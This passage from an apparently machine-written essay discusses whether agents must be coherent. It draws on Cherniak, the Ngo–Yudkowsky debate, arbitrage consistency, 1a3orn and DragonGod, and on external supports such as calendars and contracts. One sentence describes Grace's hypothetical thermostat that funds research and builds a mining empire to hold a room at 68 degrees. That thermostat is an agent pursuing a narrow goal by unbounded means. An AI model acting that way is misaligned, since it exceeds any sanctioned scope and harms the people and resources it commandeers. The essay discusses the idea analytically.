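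People also can't deliberate about every search they might make. Deciding whether to check something takes reasoning, and if they first had to reason about whether to do that reasoning, they would never begin. Cherniak concludes that mostly unconscious processes that involve no reasoning must usually select the inferences people make. Memory also limits what people can check. Cherniak's *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* argues that understanding whether someone's actions are rational requires a theory of memory, including how it keeps beliefs in separate compartments. If Monday's taxi fare never comes to mind on Tuesday, the rider can't compare it with the errand, however much she wants to be consistent. Deliberate checking can therefore cover only part of what a person thinks and wants, and she doesn't fully control which part.

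### Local consistency without an enforcer

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI system could understand the world much better than people do while being much less of an agent. *Agency and Coherence* quotes a passage from that debate in which Yudkowsky explains how a limited mind can be coherent although nothing inside it enforces coherence at every point. He compares it to arithmetic, where someone who completes a long calculation correctly ends up with a true statement about numbers because each step follows from the ones before it. Nothing in her head has to check each line against all the numbers there are.

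He thinks choices can work the same way. Suppose a creature trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up with one apple fewer than it started with. An outside process that favours success, such as evolution or the training of an AI model, will tend to eliminate patterns like this. As these patterns disappear, the creature's separate habits come to fit together, and the better they fit, the more powerful it becomes. Yudkowsky describes the result as an imperfect shadow of maximising utility.

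There is a mathematical reason to think that local corrections can add up. Suppose that someone trades a pear for 3 oranges and an orange for 2 apples, in either direction. To be consistent, she must also trade a pear for 3 × 2 = 6 apples. In general, if r(A,B) is the number of Bs she exchanges for one A, any three goods must satisfy

r(A,B) × r(B,C) = r(A,C).

If every set of three goods meets this condition, she can't lose by trading around a longer loop either. Trading A for B, B for C and C for D gives r(A,B) × r(B,C) × r(C,D) = r(A,C) × r(C,D) = r(A,D), the same rate as trading A for D directly. So no part of her has to consider more than three goods at once.

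The difficulty is that there are so many sets of three, and correcting one can make another inconsistent. A creature that learns only from its losses will also correct only the trades it happens to make. People seem to be similar, in that their choices are consistent within some settings but nothing makes them consistent across settings. People who traded with an experimenter soon stopped making the trades that cost them money, but people's consistency in an experiment did not predict their consistency in a supermarket.

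Yudkowsky's account includes a mechanism that produces coherence, but doesn't require it to be inside the agent. Evolution or training removes conflicts from the outside by making patterns that produce poor results rarer, which doesn't require any understanding of what a conflict is.

Grace's tidying machine is even simpler inside and only follows fixed if–then rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. She calls it a weak pseudo-agent because it makes some outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it or trying to become more consistent. Towards the other extreme, she imagines an improved thermostat that would pay for research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She thinks people may not be very far along the range from the tidying machine to this thermostat.

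The machine could be effective without any coherence mechanism of its own, but only in conditions that its designer had allowed for. If the owner builds a wall across the hallway, the machine will keep trying to move north. The woman who drives into roadworks out of habit makes the same kind of mistake, but she can notice the queue and think of another route. How much an agent needs to monitor itself therefore seems to depend on how often its surroundings change. The designer would also have to make the machine's rules consistent, so that no rule sent it straight back to where it had just come from.

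### Do tasks or minds have to be coherent?

If evolution and training eliminate losing patterns of behavior, agents should come under pressure to be coherent. *Agency and Coherence* illustrates this with creatures that copy themselves and have random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some creatures go in circles, turning A into B, B into C and C back into A. Others never undo their own work, so they are more likely to reach any given situation. If reaching it helps them reproduce, they will become more common. They can then exploit the creatures that go in circles, which increases the pressure to be coherent.

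The advantage of coherence depends on what an agent gives up for it. A comment on the essay compares an agent that never slips with one that slips on 1% of steps but takes 1% less time on each step. If a single slip loses the race, the faster agent wins more often than not on tasks of up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is just over 0.5. On a task of 500 steps, it would win less than 1% of the time. Coherence is therefore a much bigger advantage on long tasks than on short ones, although a fast agent that could notice and correct its slips would do better than these figures.

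1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on AI, doubts that becoming more capable makes anyone more coherent. People who want to get things done earn money, befriend powerful people and take courses, while those who want to be more coherent take long walks to reflect on what they really want, or try unfamiliar things to see if they like them. These activities compete for time, because the first mostly involve learning about the world and the second involve learning about oneself. Some people spend their whole lives looking for inner coherence and may accomplish nothing else. 1a3orn adds that people and language models both acquire a tangle of habits from others long before they can reflect on them.

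One reply was that tasks require coherence even if minds don't. Building a bridge, for example, takes thousands of actions over several years, and nearly all of them have to contribute to the bridge. Whatever carries them out, whether a person, a company or a team of AI agents, must behave much like something that wants a bridge. Another reply was that coherence only means not undermining one's own efforts, and that effective people mostly manage this when they have a definite goal, such as making money.

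1a3orn largely accepted the point about tasks, but argued that only the process that achieves something has to be coherent over time. The minds involved don't have to become more coherent. Much of the evidence about people fits this. An engineer can work on the bridge for five years while paying off the wrong credit card, and her firm can finish it even if everyone working on it has broken a New Year's resolution.

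The defender of tasks then argued that minds would also become coherent, because motives that plan ahead can control short-sighted ones and negotiate with one another, and so should gradually come to run the whole mind. 1a3orn answered that a mind's surroundings usually shape it more than its own motives do, and that other people may distrust anyone who pursues a long-term goal without restraint. Grace similarly points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Social pressure can therefore make people more predictable without making them pursue a single aim more consistently.

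DragonGod (2023), in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, points out that neither humans nor other animals behave as if they were maximising one fixed utility function, and suspects that powerful AI systems won't either. A commenter took a middle position, proposing that agents will tend to resolve explicit conflicts among things they care about a lot, but won't want to become utility maximisers because that would mean giving up some of what they care about now. This seems closest to what people do, although the Ohio students left more than a third of their conflicts in place after seeing them. Those students had little at stake, so their choices don't show what people would do about conflicts that mattered to them.

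Another commenter objected that humans may be at an early stage. They were the first species able to build an industrial civilisation, they have had little time to adapt to it, and they may build machines more coherent than themselves before they adapt. If so, human incoherence shows how far the pressure toward coherence has taken humans to date, but is much weaker evidence of where it would eventually lead.

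### Coherence that comes from outside

Much of what keeps people consistent is outside their heads. A calendar shows the woman that she has promised to be in Leeds and Cork at the same time. A budget lists the taxi fare alongside other things she could have bought with £30. A contract makes it expensive to leave a job half finished, and a colleague who needs her share of the work will ring to ask where it is.

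Even the two halves of a brain can coordinate through the rest of the body. When surgeons cut the bundle of nerves that joins them, in certain experiments each half can seem unaware of what the other is doing, yet these patients appear normal in everyday life. In Korsgaard's example of how they manage it, if the left half turns the neck to look at something, the right half feels the tug and looks too.

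Whether such supports count as coherence mechanisms depends on what they do. A calendar reveals a conflict, but someone still has to look at it and cancel one of the appointments. A contract can settle a conflict between finishing a job and leaving it by making it too expensive to leave, though it doesn't detect the conflict. The colleague on the telephone may both detect a conflict and settle it. Each is part of a process that removes conflicts, and it would be arbitrary to exclude it just because some of that process happens outside the agent's head.

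Counting them all has a drawback, however. Hardly anyone lives without calendars, contracts and other people, so the claim that agents need *some* coherence mechanism becomes almost impossible to test on human beings. Researchers could instead test how a person's choices change when she gains or loses a particular support. The bank in the Philippines came close to this when it offered its account to randomly chosen smokers, who were then more likely to quit than those not offered it. But that shows what people gain from an extra support, not how much they depend on the ones they already have. To find that out, someone would have to take the existing supports away. The shoppers and borrowers in the studies of purchases and debt presumably kept their lists, their statements and the help of their spouses throughout.

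Outside influences can also create inconsistency. The layout of card statements may encourage people to split their payments badly. If the employer in the health insurance study had withdrawn its dominated plans, its staff would have made choices that looked more coherent without any change in how they thought.

Whether a mechanism that enforces coherence is inside or outside an agent also depends on whether the agent is one person or a group. Korsgaard allows that people who need to act as a unit can form a single agent, as the members of a company do. By that standard, a couple who decide all their spending together may be one agent in financial matters, and their shared budget is part of how that agent thinks. For each partner as an individual, the same budget is an outside support that would be lost in a divorce.
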